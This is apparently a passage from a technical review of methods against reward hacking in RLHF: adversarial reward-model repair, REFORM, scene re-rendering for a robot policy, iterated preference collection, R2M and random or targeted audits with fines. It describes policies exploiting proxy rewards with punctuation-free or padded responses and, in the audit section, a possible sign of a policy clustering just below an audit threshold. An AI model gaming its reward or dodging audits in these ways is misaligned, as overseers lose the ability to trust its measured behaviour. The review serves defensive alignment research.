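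Wang, Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. Combining models from different families might reduce the problem, but it did not help when Wang, Du and colleagues tested it. They trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the scores from the Qwen and Llama proxies. Judges preferred its responses over the starting policy's in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% after training on the Qwen proxy alone. The ensemble result comes from two runs with unedited proxies.

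Disagreement between reward models may be more useful for finding failures than as a penalty. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models that differed only in the order of their data, and measured how their disagreement correlated with a gold reward. The correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary responses, so a penalty on disagreement would mostly add noise. It was −0.70 for responses from a policy trained to cause disagreement.

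### Searching for failures and retraining

Bukharin and colleagues built a repair method, Adv-RM, on this observation. They train an adversarial policy whose reward is $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, where $r_1$ is the score from the reward model under repair, $r_2$ is the score from another reward model, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. The policy receives this reward only if $r_1$ is above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and a lower one otherwise. It therefore learns to write responses that the first model scores high and the second scores low.

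The team keeps the responses with the most extreme disagreement and pairs each one with an ordinary response that scores above average. It labels the ordinary response as better in every pair, so the method needs no human annotation. The team then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch and attacks the new model too.

In the main experiment, proxy reward models with 8 billion parameters learned from the labels of a gold model with 70 billion. Under the stricter criterion, an attack succeeded if the proxy scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all the test prompts, compared with 1.3% for a policy trained for too long on the proxy. Adv-RM also fooled three leading reward models, with 27 to 340 billion parameters, more than 80% of the time. Some of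 the responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

After two rounds of repair, the attack stopped working. Policies could then train on the repaired reward model for about three times as many steps as on a conventional one before they showed signs of exploiting it. The retraining is an edit, so this result is direct evidence that an edit can withstand optimisation better when its examples come from a policy that was searching for failures.

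If both reward models overrate exploit B, the adversarial policy gains little by producing it, so the search can miss it. Attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, which shows that the reward model resists this attack, but a different search might still succeed. The automatic labels could also be wrong, because the two reward models might disagree about an unusual but good response. That was rare in the main experiment, where the gold model rated almost all the attacks very poorly.

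*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which searches for a reward model's scoring errors without using a second reward model. REFORM writes responses one token at a time, using one policy trained on human preferences and another trained on the same preferences reversed. It chooses likely tokens from the first policy that lower the score, which produces good responses that the reward model underrates. It chooses likely tokens from the reversed policy that raise the score, which produces bad responses that the reward model overrates.

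The researchers do this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model separates most clearly, because earlier work suggests that these pairs influence it most. They keep the new responses that reverse the correct ranking, add them to the data with the right labels and retrain the model.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two sets of safety preferences, of 42,537 and 75,077 pairs. To measure robustness, they used another language model to alter the test responses by adding unnecessary text, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, a later version of their paper, adds a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered responses. The search adapted to the model under attack, exploiting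 a multilingual weakness in Qwen that it did not find in Mistral.

Pathmanathan and Huang also optimised policies against the repaired reward models, using best-of-N and two training methods. The responses stayed as readable, varied and useful as before. This is good evidence that the repair did no general harm, but a new exploit might not affect readability or variety. REFORM also depends on the two policies producing responses that really are good or bad. The researchers suggest that human annotators could check the labels.

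### Removing what earns the unwanted reward

A search collects examples of failure and relies on retraining to generalise from them. Luo and colleagues instead removed what made opening the wrong drawer score well. Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most other failures showed little progress and scored low, so a policy could raise its reward by opening either drawer.

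In the corrected version, the researchers re-render the camera images before scoring, with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. Over three training runs on the corrected reward, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, close to the results with the simulator's own record.

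The team then ran the trained policies on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2% of trials after training on the original reward and 10.8% after training on the corrected one, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy. Success rates after training were almost the same, at 17.5% with the original reward and 18.3% with the corrected one.

This is one of the clearest tests of an edit under optimisation, because the researchers measured both the intended behaviour and the fault without using the reward model. The correction also covers every way of moving the wrong object, much as removing the feature shared by exploits A and B would cover both. But it requires a simulator that can redraw the scene and an instruction that identifies the relevant objects, and it would not help if the robot handled the right object badly.

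Luo and colleagues could also predict the fault before training. Their rule is a version of the covariance forecast, in which an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and under the rule only one of three arrangements was vulnerable. Training raised the share of wrong cubes from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise it in the other two.

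### Repeated rounds of preference collection

Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs instead of searching for failures. This brings the reward model's training data closer to what the policy produces. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the better answers, and the team trained a new proxy reward model. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Most settings had eight repetitions.

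Over-optimisation generally decreased from round toround. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setting. Proxies trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far led to much higher gold rewards than proxies trained on only the latest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Wolf and colleagues got reliable results when they restarted from the original policy every round, though this left the policy less room to improve. When they continued from an already optimised policy, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Repairing the reward may therefore not be enough to repair a policy that has already exploited the old reward.

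The proxies were unedited. Each new proxy starts from the same base model, so an edit to the previous proxy's reward head would be lost unless developers applied it again. The new comparisons might make a correction for length unnecessary, but they would not restore a norm added by an edit unless the people or models supplying the labels applied that norm.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Wolf and colleagues used a fixed gold model for all the labels, which gave the proxies a stable target. The danger is probably greater when the labels come from the system being trained.

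### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

Collecting labels in every round is expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. Besides the text of a response, the reward model receives the policy's final internal states for that text. A small added module combines these with the reward model's own representation, and the reward head computes the score. Only these two parts of the reward model change during training.

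For each prompt, R2M pairs the responses with the highest and lowest current scores and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It then trains on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that widens the score differences when all the responses to a prompt have similar scores.

The experiments started from an unedited reward model with 8 billion parameters. R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama policy of the same size from 28.4% to 34.5% on a standard chat benchmark. Updating the reward head alone gave 31.0%, and replacing the policy's internal states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from an AI-labelled dataset rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

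These gains are substantial, but R2M's labelling is a serious weakness when the aim is to protect an edit. If exploit B has the highest score among the responses, R2M labels it as the best and trains the reward model to prefer it even more. The accuracy test might miss this because it uses ordinary preference pairs. Huang, Xia and colleagues also found that the policy moved further from the reference policy with R2M, which makes it more likely to reach something the edit missed.

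### Auditing the policy's responses

Audits bring outside judgment into training at a lower cost than labelling everything. Wang, Du and colleagues audited each response with probability $p$. An unaudited response received the proxy reward. An audited one received

$$R = z_g - F \cdot \max(0,\ \rho - \tau),$$

where $z_g$ is the gold reward, $\rho$ is the rent, $\tau$ is a tolerance and $F$ is the size of the fine. The tolerance was the 90th percentile of rent among the starting policy's responses.

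Audits can work against an exploit that nobody has identified. Let B have a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of 0, with a tolerance of 1. At $p = 0.05$ and $F = 20$, its expected reward is

$$0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times (0 - 20 \times 2) = 0.85,$$

which is below the reward of 1 for ordinary answers. Because the audits sample from the current policy, they also catch B more often as it becomes more common. No fixed set of test examples does that.

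The main experiment held the expected fine constant at $p \times F = 1$. Wang, Du and colleagues trained the Qwen policy on the Qwen proxy three times per setting, and the Gemma judges compared the final responses with the starting policy's.

| Audit probability | Fine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. Across the three audit settings, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in audit probability (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came as that probability rose from 2% to 5%. The rare severe audits halved the capture index, from 0.41 to 0.20, but the judges rated the responses almost no better.

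This is partly because rare, large fines make training erratic. The algorithm compares each response with others to the same prompt, and the most negative comparison was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% and −1.3 with none. A few fined responses can dominate an update, while most examples of an exploit go unaudited. With 512 responses per step, a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of responses would be audited about once every 100 steps at $p = 0.02$ and once every 10 at $p = 0.2$.

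More frequent audits also add more gold reward to the training signal, which could explain some of the improvement without any deterrence. To test this, the researchers ran 5% audits with no fine, which raised the win rate by 1.4 points, about a third of the gain with the fine. Fines therefore seem to matter, but the researchers ran this test at only one audit rate, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage at 20% comes from the extra gold reward.

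### Random and targeted audits

A targeted audit checks responses that look suspicious. Wang, Du and colleagues audited a response whenever the Qwen proxy scored it above the Llama proxy by more than a fixed amount, set so that 5% of the starting policy's responses would qualify. The win rate was 73.1%, the highest of any partial audit. But the proxies disagreed more as training went on, so the researchers ended up auditing 8.2% of responses. The gain per thousand audits was 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for random audits of 5% of responses.

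Random audits have a predictable cost, and the policy can't avoid them by staying below a threshold. With targeted audits, 3.7% more responses fell just under the threshold than a smooth distribution would contain. With random audits, used as a control, the excess at the same point was 0.1%. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero (−0.2% to 7.6%), so this is at most an early sign of avoidance. If the effect is real, the policy can recover reward just outside the area that targeted audits cover, as it can with a local edit.

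For comparison, the same experiment tested a simple edit, a length penalty. In trial runs of 150 steps, the team chose a penalty that kept responses within 4% of their original length, but it was too strong for a 600-step run. Responses shrank from 218 tokens to 152, and the win rate was 60.4%, below the result with no intervention.

All the audits used one unedited proxy and one small policy. Combining them with an edited reward model should be straightforward, since an audit replaces the proxy's score regardless of how that score was produced. The gold reward can be an ordinary quality judgment when the edit is a correction, but when the edit adds a norm, the auditor has to apply that norm too. Otherwise the audit may penalise the policy for the behaviour the edit was meant to encourage.
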